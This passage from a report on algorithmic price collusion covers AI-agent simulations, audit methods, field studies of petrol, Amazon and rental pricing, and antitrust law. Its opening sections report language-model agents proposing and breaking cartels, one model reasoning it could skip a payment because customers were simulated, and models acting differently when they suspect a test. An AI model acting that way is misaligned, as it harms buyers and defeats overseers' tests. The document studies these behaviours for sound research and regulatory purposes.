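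The mistake matters because the larger figure makes collusion look like the winning strategy. In the June round, Fable 5 proposed all the cartels and finished last of the three. Blockchain News' *GPT 5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs Vending Bench Arena* attributes GPT-5.5's April win to cleaner tactics, but it relies on a social media post by the head of OpenAI, which makes that model. Balances also depend on buying stock cheaply and keeping the machine filled, so they can't show how much the agents earned from the cartels.

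### What the simulations leave uncertain

The Arena's goal may go beyond profit. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests of Claude models, reproduces part of the system prompt used for Claude Mythos Preview. The prompt includes a statement that the agents are competing and a threat to shut down those that underperform. An agent with that instruction has to earn more than its rivals, which it can do by proposing a truce and then breaking it, but not by joining a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally. If Opus 5 had a similar prompt, this could explain many of its broken truces, and an ordinary seller's agent, told only to make money, might keep its agreements for longer. A count of cartels also doesn't measure harm to buyers, since a truce that one side breaks the next day barely affects what they pay.

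Models that suspect they are in a simulation may behave differently in a real shop. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs thinks such awareness often helped the model justify its conduct. If so, the tests overstate how readily it would collude when the customers are real. The tests could also understate this, because a model that expects someone to check its behaviour has a reason to be careful. Fish and colleagues' experiments are less likely to overstate collusion, because their agents didn't have to justify anything they called illegal. Keeping a price high and worrying about price wars is ordinary business advice.

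Fish and colleagues also kept most of the simplifications of the Q-learning experiments, such as constant costs. According to the fragility study, firms began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist, although several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Until such data appear, the simulations can show that a profit goal is enough to produce high prices, but not how often this happens among real sellers.

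Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, which is enough to establish that the first prompt led to higher prices, because the difference was large and consistent. Five Arena runs are enough to show that a model will propose a cartel, but not to rank models by how often they do it. Results for one model are a poor guide to the next, as the reversal between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shows, so a seller can't rely on an earlier test after its vendor updates the model.

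Future models may also learn from this research. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that language models pick up collusive pricing from public documents about antitrust, including academic papers like their own. A recent model may even have been trained on the prices earlier agents reached in the grinder market. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of their runs, which makes the familiar numbers harder to recognise but leaves the rest of the setup unchanged.

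## Testing whether an algorithm is colluding

Whether two sellers who both charge 1.925 for a coffee grinder are colluding depends on how each would respond if the other cut its price. In a settled market neither seller cuts its price, so the price history doesn't show how the other would respond. Depending on their access, a tester has to provoke the response, work it out from the software's strategy, or look for signs of it in a seller's records. Investigators who see only public prices have to rely on screens, which a later section covers.

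### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Calvano and colleagues forced single price cuts on their Q-learning agents. Language-model agents are harder to test this way because they can answer the same message differently each time, so a rival's price might have changed without the cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, deal with this by running two copies of the market on the same random numbers:

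1. Let the agents set prices for a while, then save the market, including the price history, the agents' notes and the random numbers still to come.
2. Continue the market unchanged.
3. Continue a copy in which one seller has to charge, say, 10 percent less for one period and then chooses freely again.
4. Divide the difference between the rival's prices in the two runs by the size of the cut.
5. Compare the undercutting seller's profit in the two runs over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods, with later profits discounted.

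Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. The rival's response is the share of that cut it matches in the next period, so it is 1 if the rival also moves to 1.63 and 0 if it stays at 1.81. A response above 0 isn't enough to show punishment, because in this market a seller that only maximises its current profit also matches 0.29 to 0.44 of a cut. The evidence points to an enforced high price when the rival matches more than that and the seller that cut its price ends up with less profit.

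By this measure, Fish and colleagues' language-model agents had a response of at most about 0.1. A seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 for one period gains 0.074. If a rival then lowers its own price by a tenth of that cut, the first seller loses only 0.013 per period. The rival's response would have to last at least six periods to make undercutting unprofitable.

Tran and Yu also ran the test on agents whose behaviour they knew. Agents told to punish price cuts should fail it, and agents that care only about the current period should pass. They also multiplied all prices by ten, which should leave the degree of collusion unchanged. If it changes, the agent is probably following a fixed rule about numbers. A complete audit would force each seller in turn to cut its price, because one seller may punish cuts while the other ignores them, as den Boer and colleagues' example showed.

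### The same price with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu used the test to study what agents learn from different rivals. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in the grinder market by reinforcement learning, which makes profitable choices more likely. The untrained model priced far above the monopoly level and did not respond to its rival. After training against copies of itself, it charged 0.50 above cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, and still did not respond to its rival.

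The researchers then trained the model against a rival that copied the model's last price. The model learned to keep its price high because the rival matched every cut. When they paired the trained model with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other cut its price by 10 percent, and the cut raised the undercutting seller's profit by 39 percent of one period's competitive profit. The model had learned to avoid price cuts that a rival would punish, but it had not learned to punish a rival's cuts. All three training runs gave the same result.

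A third version, trained against a rival that regularly undercut it, learned to match the cuts. Two copies of it also charged 2.00 and earned almost the same profit as the previous pair, but each matched a 10 percent cut in full. In the first training run, the seller that made the cut lost 18 percent of a period's competitive profit. Only this pair enforced its high price. An investigator comparing the two markets' prices and profits would see no difference and, because prices hardly moved, would have no pattern of reactions to analyse.

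The enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, narrowly in two of them, and price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. The finding is still relevant to vendors because nobody trained this model to support a high price. It learned to match price cuts as a defense against one rival, and the same behavior acted as enforcement when the model competed against a copy of itself. This could happen in a real market if competing sellers rent the same software.

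Of nine models prompted without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but the test could not establish that the cut lost money. GPT-5.2 also reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its answers. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of their answers but never retaliated, so what an agent writes is a poor substitute for testing how it responds to a price cut.

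The tester doesn't control the buyers or rival software in a real market, so the test would have to run in a replica with an estimated demand formula. If the replica understates how many buyers a price cut attracts, undercutting will look less profitable than it is, and the tester may report deterrence that doesn't exist. A test that uses a one-period cut can also miss agents that punish only large or lasting cuts.

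Pricing software could also be designed to pass a simulated test and still collude in the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Pricing software takes in so much data that a tester can try only a small part of the possible situations, and a developer could hide collusive behaviour in the rest. A clean result is also weak evidence about software that has kept learning or been updated since the test.

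### Reading a frozen strategy

A tester who can't run the whole market may still be able to query the pricing software. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose freezing both sellers' strategies and querying each one for its next price after every possible pair of last-period prices. With 15 possible prices, that takes 225 queries per seller. The results form a strategy graph, in which an arrow leads from each pair of prices to the next. Wherever the sellers start, the arrows eventually lead into a loop, which may be a single pair of prices that repeats forever.

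When two sellers each choose among three prices, there are nine price pairs. If both always return to the competitive price, every pair leads straight to it. If they punish undercutting, most pairs lead to low prices before returning to the high one. In one such equilibrium, only two pairs lead directly to the high price, including the pair in which both sellers already charge it. The other seven pass through the pair in which both charge the competitive price.

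The audit measures how many starting points share a single bottleneck, how many pairs lead directly into the loop, and the average number of steps to reach the loop. It doesn't require estimates of demand, costs or the competitive price.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of strategies learned by Q-learning agents with varying patience. The profit gain index had a correlation of 0.67 with bottleneck size, −0.67 with the number of pairs leading directly into the loop, and 0.57 with the average number of steps. In runs where the most patient agents had an index above 0.8, the median bottleneck lay on the path of 223 of the 224 pairs that could have passed through it.

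With a correlation of 0.67, the measure accounts for less than half of the variation in the index, and no cutoff separates collusive strategies from competitive ones. Part of the correlation comes from mixing patient and impatient agents. It was 0.73 among the most patient agents but practically zero among the least patient, which rarely colluded. A bottleneck may also have an innocent cause, such as an operational limit or an arbitrary response to prices the agent rarely encountered in training. The researchers propose using the method to choose cases for closer investigation.

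The test also misses sellers who punish a price cut by competing forever. Their strategies split the map into two parts, and the measures cover only the larger part, which leads to the competitive price. In the three-price market, 28 equilibria look competitive by these measures, but 27 of them contain a high price protected by the threat of permanent competition. The algorithms rarely learned such strategies.

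The number of questions also grows quickly. Four sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of two periods could face about 2.6 billion situations. No one can list every situation that a language-model agent could face if it reads its own notes. The tester still has to verify that the strategy that answered the questions is the one setting prices in the shop.

### Testing a seller's own records

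The regret test of Hartline and colleagues doesn't require access to the pricing software or to rivals' prices. It treats a seller as not colluding if the seller charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals charge at that moment. A seller that holds a collusive price passes up a profitable price cut in every period, and the lost profit adds up. The test ignores future retaliation, so a seller can't justify its high price by saying that a cut would start a price war.

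Regret is how much more the seller would have earned per period by consistently replacing its chosen prices with others, given what rivals charged. For a seller with cost $c$ over $T$ periods, it is

$$R(c)=\sum_{p}\max_{q}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(p)\Big[(q-c)\,x_t(q)-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big]$$

Here $w_t(p)$ is the probability that the software chose price $p$ in period $t$, and $x_t(p)$ is the share of potential buyers who would have bought at that price. For each price the seller used, the formula finds the best replacement $q$, then adds up the gains.

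A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would earn. Hartline and colleagues give an example where this isn't enough. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more than this combination, so seller 1 passes the weaker test. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and the full measure detects this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker test also fails without such private information, because one seller can steer another's learning software to prices above the competitive level while both sellers pass the test.

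The seller has to give the regulator its price and sales for each period, along with the probabilities its software used to pick the price. The regulator also needs a range of plausible costs. The probabilities are necessary because nobody can observe what the seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. If the software charges a price in a randomly chosen third of periods, the regulator can use sales in those periods to estimate sales at that price in the others. If the choice weren't random, the seller might have charged that price only when demand was weak, and the estimate would be misleading.

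### Six periods by hand

Suppose seller 1's software charges 1.925 with probability 2/3 and 1.662 with probability 1/3 in every period, while its rival always charges 1.925. To estimate sales at each price, the auditor divides actual sales by the probability of the price charged and enters zero for the other price.

| Period | Price charged | Share of buyers | Estimate for 1.662 | Estimate for 1.925 |
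|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.547 |
| 3 | 1.662 | 0.622 | 1.866 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 1.662 | 0.622 | 1.866 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.547 |
| Average | | | 0.622 | 0.365 |

The averages are right, even though a share of 1.866 makes no sense for a single period. They are exact here because the software happened to use each price as often as its probability implies.

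At a cost of 1.00, the seller earns 0.412 per period at a price of 1.662 and 0.337 at 1.925. Replacing 1.925 with 1.662 would gain 0.074 in each period when the seller charged 1.925, which is two-thirds of them. Replacing 1.662 would gain nothing. The estimated regret is therefore 0.049 per period, about 14 percent of the seller's average profit.

To pass, the estimate plus a margin of error must be no more than twice a target set by the regulator. The margin is

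$$\frac{k\,\bar p}{T}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{w_{t,\min}}+1\right)^{2}}$$

where $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error and $w_{t,\min}$ the smallest probability the software gave any price in period $t$. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the margin after six periods is 20, almost 50 times the most this seller could earn in a period. No seller could pass on so little data.

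With a target of 0.02, the margin falls to 0.02 after about six million periods. A period can be a single buyer's visit, but six million visits is still far more data than a small shop has. With 15 prices, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, the formula requires about 400 billion visits. The formula gives an amount that is enough even in the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a lot of data and consider it best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

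The 2024 test also required the software to charge every price on its list some of the time. Sellers could meet this requirement by adding random prices, but giving each of 15 prices a 1 percent chance would make the software price at random 15 percent of the time. The 2025 refinement drops the requirement. The auditor instead makes the worst-case assumption that an untested price would sell as much as the next lower price the seller did charge, or to every potential buyer if the seller charged nothing lower. This rule barely hurts a seller that uses 2.99 and skips 3.00.

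Skipping low prices raises estimated regret much more. If the list in the example also included 1.473, which the software never charged, the auditor would credit that price with a profit of 0.473 instead of the 0.368 it would really earn. Estimated regret would then rise from 0.049 to 0.111. A seller that wants to pass the audit therefore has to try low prices now and then.

### High prices that pass, and honest sellers that fail

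The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so the test uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. In the six-period example, regret falls to zero at a cost of 1.29, because both prices would then be equally profitable. With the same averages over six million visits, the seller would fail at its true cost of 1.00 but pass if the regulator accepted a cost of 1.20 as plausible.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning agents. The agents' prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, while the highest equilibrium prices were 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With an example threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the test at its true cost but pass at the assumed one. This comparison leaves out the margin of error, which would have been above 100 after the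 simulation's million rounds because the software charged most prices only about once in 2,000 rounds. A regulator could narrow the range of costs by investigating the seller's actual costs or requiring pricing software to log the cost the seller entered.

Modest overpricing is also hard to detect. If both grinder sellers charge 1.56, buyers pay 6 percent more than the competitive price, but, as with Frick's agents, a seller could gain very little by cutting its price, at most about 0.002. To detect a missed gain that small, the regulator would need a target of about 0.001, and each tenfold reduction in the target requires a hundred times as much data.

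The slow and fast sellers from the earlier example, which charge 1.64 and 1.545, can both pass the audit. If the audit counts a day as one period, the slow seller's sales on days with lower test prices already include the rival's response, so the records correctly show that a price cut doesn't raise profit. The fast seller has no regret either, since it always charges its most profitable price.

The test fails the unresponsive seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' theorem and passes the learner, but it also fails software that optimises badly. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) adds that competitive behaviour by a single seller is straightforward to define, while people can disagree about what counts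 as collusion. A failed test therefore shows that the seller did not price competitively. To find out whether it colluded, an investigator would still need to know how its rivals respond to a price cut.

A pass applies only to the period the records cover. Software that chose at random between a collusive and a competitive algorithm would pass if it happened to run the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues also accept this outcome, because data from one run can't show what the software might have done instead. Every update requires new records.

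| Access | Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running software and a market that the tester can copy | Forced price cut | Rivals' responses that make undercutting unprofitable | Punishment only of large or lasting cuts; situations outside the test; behaviour hidden from testers; errors in the replica's demand; later changes to the software |
| Frozen strategies that answer questions | Strategy graph | Return paths that run through a punishment phase | Permanent punishment; whether prices are high; strategies that keep learning or choose at random; software that differs from the version tested |
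| The seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, plus a range of costs | Regret test | Profitable price changes that the seller consistently passed up | High prices that fit a higher plausible cost; modest overpricing; high prices caused by differences in speed; the reason for a failure |

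## What has been measured in real markets

Researchers who study real markets see prices, and sometimes sales, but seldom the software that sets the prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes three obstacles. Researchers usually have to infer which sellers use pricing software. Sellers who adopt it also differ from those who don't, since a well-run shop may buy the software and charge more for reasons unrelated to it. Even if the software did raise prices, it may have done so by finding customers willing to pay more, without collusion.

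Opinions differ on how much field evidence there is. Lee describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices as substantial. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority referred to "a few real-world, empirical studies" and named two, one on German petrol stations and one on Amazon sellers.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, which gives researchers detailed data and lets pricing software track every rival. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these data to examine what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

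The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each behaviour, they found the week in which it changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within a four-week window. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

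Adopters differed from other stations, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a particular station would. A brand's headquarters may help all its stations pay for new technology, whatever the conditions at any one of them. By this estimate, adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 percent. The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did.

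A station's margin is only a small part of the price at the pump. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre, a 40 percent increase in its margin adds 4 cents to the price, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank.

Better forecasting or lower costs do not easily explain the pattern, because they should help a station whether or not its neighbour has the software, and even if it has no neighbour. Where all stations had adopted, a station also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Tougher competition can also lead to quick matching, but it would have lowered margins.

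The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. A brand that reorganised its pricing in 2017 for some other reason could show the same sudden changes and raise its margins. Using the brand's adoption as a predictor wouldn't solve this, because the reorganisation would affect the whole brand. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. In earlier drafts, the average increase was 9 percent, and it was 28 percent where both stations in a pair adopted.

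The data also don't show how the software kept margins up. The immediate price cuts could be punishment that the software learned or a price-matching rule that somebody chose. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* adds that when all sellers use fast automated pricing, it can support collusive prices without traditional collusive strategies. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor's software. They also know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively.

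### Repricers on Amazon and Bol.com

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using repricing tools lowered their prices by 17 percent, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent. Where sellers regularly reset their prices to a higher level, prices rose instead. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

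The data came from a company that reprices products for Amazon sellers, so the software was visible, unlike at the petrol stations. A resetting repricer undercuts its rivals until it reaches a minimum price, then jumps back to a maximum. A rival's undercutting software responds by raising its own price to just below the new one. Once-a-day resets mostly happened at around 4 a.m. Chicago time, when few people are shopping and a high price loses the seller few sales.

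A technical limitation made it possible to check whether the resets caused rivals to raise their prices. The company's system was sometimes too busy to carry out every reset its customers had scheduled, usually because of activity on unrelated products. On days when a scheduled reset went through, the resetting seller's price was about 8 percent higher than on days when it failed. Competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher on average, and the Buy Box price was 1.9 percent higher. Sellers can't easily time such failures, so these differences are good evidence that rivals were following the resets.

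The two main estimates nearly cancel. If repricing lowers the market price of a 50-dollar product by 9.67 percent, buyers pay 45.17 dollars. If resetting then raises the price by 11.4 percent, they pay 50.31 dollars. This is only a rough guide because the estimates may not apply to the same products, but it shows why someone looking at a snapshot of a market with repricers could conclude either that they lower prices or that they raise them.

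Resetting was still relatively rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle of undercutting and resetting will be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise significantly as more sellers adopt the strategy. This forecast assumes that the available tools stay the same.

On Bol.com, the effect of algorithms also depended on who else was selling. Wieting and Sapi (2021), in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, followed about 2,800 popular products for more than two months. Prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed in a market with a medium number of sellers. With enough competitors, algorithmic sellers competed fiercely and lowered the Buy Box price. They were also more likely to win the Buy Box, so buyers saw their prices more often.

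The Bol.com researchers identified several pricing patterns often associated with collusion, but they had no information about the software that produced them. Differences between sellers who adopt pricing software and those who don't could also distort the comparison. For example, two sellers might both turn to software for products that are in short supply, which would be expensive anyway.

### Rents in the United States

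Many large US landlords use software that recommends a rent for each flat. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified these landlords by hand from archived industry surveys, vendors' press releases and management companies' social media profiles, rather than inferring from prices who used the software. They combined this information with rents and occupancy in apartment buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. Until 2017, RealPage's YieldStar and a rival of similar size, LRO, dominated the market. RealPage then bought LRO.

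During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used pricing software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than comparable buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty flats. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute the recession result to the software adjusting faster to demand, because coordination would not lower rents in a recession. The higher rents in the recovery are consistent with either faster adjustment or coordination.

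In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster adjustment can't explain this on its own, because it would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The number of buildings using the other vendor's software made no significant difference. But the software might be more common where landlords' costs are higher, which would produce the same pattern.

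To separate the two, the researchers estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between flats. From this they calculated the markup over cost that a landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup if it maximised the joint profit of all landlords using the same software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's costs. If the assumption behind an estimate is right, that estimate should not vary with things that affect only markups, such as how similar nearby buildings are.

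The joint-profit assumption fitted better for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO before the merger, but not significantly better across the two groups or for the merged company. The test only shows which of two assumptions fits better, and its result depends on the estimate of tenants' demand. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they do not detect an act of coordination, and they add in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

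The estimated cost to tenants is also more than twice as high in the slides. The table converts both versions into dollars, using the ten-city sample's average rent of $1,431 a month.

| | Paper, 18 February 2026 | Slides, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra markup per flat per month | $25 | $53 |
| Share of the average rent | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Cost to one tenant per year | $300 | $636 |
| Cost for 4.2 million flats per year | $1.26 billion | $2.67 billion |

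The paper gives a total of about 1.5 billion dollars, which is more than its monthly figure implies. With either figure, a tenant would hardly notice the difference in one month's rent, but it adds up over a year's lease. The difference may be small partly because the buildings are about 95 percent full. Tenants who want to leave an expensive building have few vacant flats to move to, so landlords have less competition to remove.

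*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), also tried to isolate the cost of coordination. It used an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates. A building that raises its rent by 1 percent on its own loses 4.79 percent of its demand, but if all buildings do so together, demand falls by only 1.93 percent. According to the appendix, the CEA interpolated between these two figures based on the share of flats priced with RealPage's software.

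With a quarter of flats on the software, the interpolated demand elasticity is about 4.1. By the standard markup formula, rents would then be about 5 percent higher than without coordination if costs stayed the same. Using the elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30 from the February 2026 slides, the same calculation gives 8.5 percent, so the result depends heavily on how readily tenants move. The method also assumes that users of the software coordinate, so it can't show whether they do.

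The software might also change rents simply by pooling landlords' data. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that economic theory suggests shared information can change prices even if nobody colludes. For example, a landlord who learns that demand is stronger than expected may raise the rent. The draft sets out a model for separating this effect from collusion.

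### Project Nessie

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of the case concerns an Amazon pricing tool called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, which GeekWire quotes, the tool identified products for which Amazon predicted that other online stores would follow its price increases. It then raised the prices of those products and kept them up after the other stores followed.

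The FTC claims that Amazon began testing the algorithm in 2010 to see whether other retailers tracked its prices (Insurance Journal, 2023). It says the tool earned Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit, which Courthouse News dates to 2014 to 2019. The FTC also alleges in its complaint that in 2018 alone, Amazon used the tool to set prices for items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times (Fortune, 2023).

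Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Its spokesperson, Tim Doyle, said Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from setting unsustainably low prices. He said it ran on some products for a few years, didn't work as intended and ended several years ago. The FTC replies that Amazon describes the tool only as "currently paused" and that the company considered experiments to improve it in 2020 and 2021.

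The allegations remain unproven, and *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals*, a UCLA Anderson Review article on a 2026 working paper, treats the case as ongoing. If the FTC is right, people at Amazon deliberately designed the tool to raise prices beyond its own site. But the other stores may have known nothing about it. A shop whose software copies Amazon's price would have helped keep the price up just by following its usual rule.

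The working paper, by Eunsun Kim, suggests that Amazon more recently influenced prices by following its rivals' increases. Kim recorded the prices of 216 products, such as headphones and vacuum cleaners, about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025. In more than 91 percent of the two-hour periods with a price change, only one retailer changed its price, so she could usually tell who moved first. Amazon raised its price more than 30 percent of the time shortly after a rival's increase, compared with about 10 percent of the time when there had been no such increase. After accounting for differences between products, retailers and dates, Kim estimated that a rival's increase made Amazon nearly 13 percentage points more likely to raise its own price, about 3.5 times the response of the other major platforms as a group.

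About 40 percent of Amazon's responses matched the rival's new price. Two weeks later, two-thirds of the increases Amazon had matched were still in place, compared with about half of those it hadn't. Rivals that can count on Amazon to follow have less to lose by raising a price. But a supplier's price increase could also lead several retailers to raise prices one after another, and Amazon may be more likely to match increases that reflect a lasting change in cost. Kim takes no position on whether her data prove or disprove collusion.

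She also simulated two Q-learning retailers. When one retailer attracted most shoppers at equal prices and could respond more reliably, it matched its rival's price increases more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent when neither had an advantage. The smaller retailer's agent learned that raising its price was profitable, but the larger retailer collected most of the extra profit. The simulation shows that trial-and-error learning can produce the pattern in the data, but the data don't show what software the real retailers used.

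### What buyers gain from pricing software

Pricing software can also benefit buyers. The Competition and Markets Authority says it can lower sellers' costs, make it easier for new sellers to enter a market, and adjust prices faster when demand or supply changes.

In field studies, repricing tools on Amazon initially lowered prices, and during a recession the US apartment software filled flats that would otherwise have stood empty. On Bol.com, algorithms lowered prices even for products with only one seller. Wieting and Sapi attribute this to managers having too many products to price by hand, which leaves some prices above the most profitable level until software corrects them.

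Pricing that tracks demand more closely can mean higher prices, as tenants found in the recovery. Estimates of what software costs buyers also depend on which effects they include. The White House report deliberately counted only the effect of coordination on rents, not the overall effect of algorithmic pricing. If software both improves pricing and weakens competition, buyers could end up better or worse off, and the result may differ between a recession and a recovery.

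### Did anyone intend the high prices?

Fisher (2026) claims in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* that empirical evidence shows pricing algorithms facilitate price coordination. He wrote the paper for the American Antitrust Institute, which advocates stronger competition policy. The German and US studies give this claim considerable support, although neither shows how the software kept prices high. His further claim, that algorithms using machine learning "learn" to collude on their own, rests on simulations.

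In most of the field cases, somebody chose a strategy that affects rivals' prices. Amazon sellers who reset their prices use a feature that vendors developed to get competitors to follow, though a seller who accepts the default setting may not have thought about its purpose. According to the FTC, Amazon deliberately designed Nessie to affect rivals' prices. Landlords who use RealPage's software may only want a good price for each flat, but their competitors buy from the same vendor, so coordination could come from the vendor's design without any independent agents learning to cooperate.

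The German petrol stations come closest to coordination that nobody intended. Clark and Ershov report that vendors say their software seeks to maximise profit, learns from the results of its own prices and runs without human intervention at a large majority of customers. A station owner who bought it may not have given it any instructions about rivals. But these are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and Friberg found that only a handful of Swedish petrol stations use AI for pricing. If the German software mostly follows preset rules, a person may have told it to match every price cut.

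Prices alone aren't enough to answer this question. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol stations' pricing software. The census would also show whether neighbouring stations use the same product.

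## When using pricing software counts as an unlawful agreement

If neighbouring petrol stations shared a pricing software vendor, that alone would not make their prices unlawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Both rules require some understanding between businesses, so a high price by itself does not violate them.

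The understanding need not be written or spoken. Under US law, according to the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), it can be a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Lawyers call an unspoken understanding a tacit agreement, which is easy to confuse with what economists call tacit collusion. When sellers keep prices high only because they expect retaliation, US courts call it conscious parallelism and allow it. Sellers have an agreement if they have committed to a shared plan. Since prices can be the same in both cases, courts have to infer the agreement from other evidence.

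In a concerted practice, which is looser than an agreement, competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. EU law still lets a seller watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them independently.

### Sellers who programmed their agreement

The clearest cases involve posters sold on Amazon. In the United States, David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, fixed prices with competitors from September 2013 to January 2014. According to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the conspirators adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes and wrote code that made the software follow their agreement. In 2015, Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Individuals convicted under the Sherman Act face up to ten years in prison.

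In the British case, Trod bought posters wholesale from GB eye, which also sold them directly to the public. Trod objected that its supplier was undercutting it, according to Travers Smith's *Price-fixing*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that the two companies then agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site whenever no third seller was cheaper. Each company configured its repricing software to carry out the agreement. According to the CMA's *Case 50223* (2016), the arrangement began by March 2011 and lasted until at least July 2015.

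GB eye reported the cartel and received immunity, while the CMA fined Trod £163,371. Trod's administrators also agreed to pay a $50,000 fine in the United States over a similar agreement with a different company (Digital Business Lawyer, 2017). The CMA later had Trod's managing director disqualified, the first time it had used that power for a breach of competition law, according to Fieldfisher.

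The software settings alone could not have proved the British case. Many repricers let a seller ignore particular competitors, and the settings may look the same whether a seller decided alone never to undercut GB eye or the two companies promised not to undercut each other. Only the second is a cartel, so investigators need evidence of the promise. In this case, that evidence came from one of the companies that made it.

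### Separate contracts with one vendor

Sellers who use the same pricing software may never contact each other. US lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, each seller as a spoke, and an understanding among the sellers as the rim. Without that understanding, the sellers only have separate contracts with the same vendor. Competitors who agree to fix prices through a vendor break the law whether or not prices rise.

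The Ninth Circuit considered contracts of this kind in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Guests had sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and the software company Cendyn. The hotels gave Cendyn's software their prices and occupancy, and it recommended room rates at least daily. An "autopilot" setting could upload the rates without action by the hotel.

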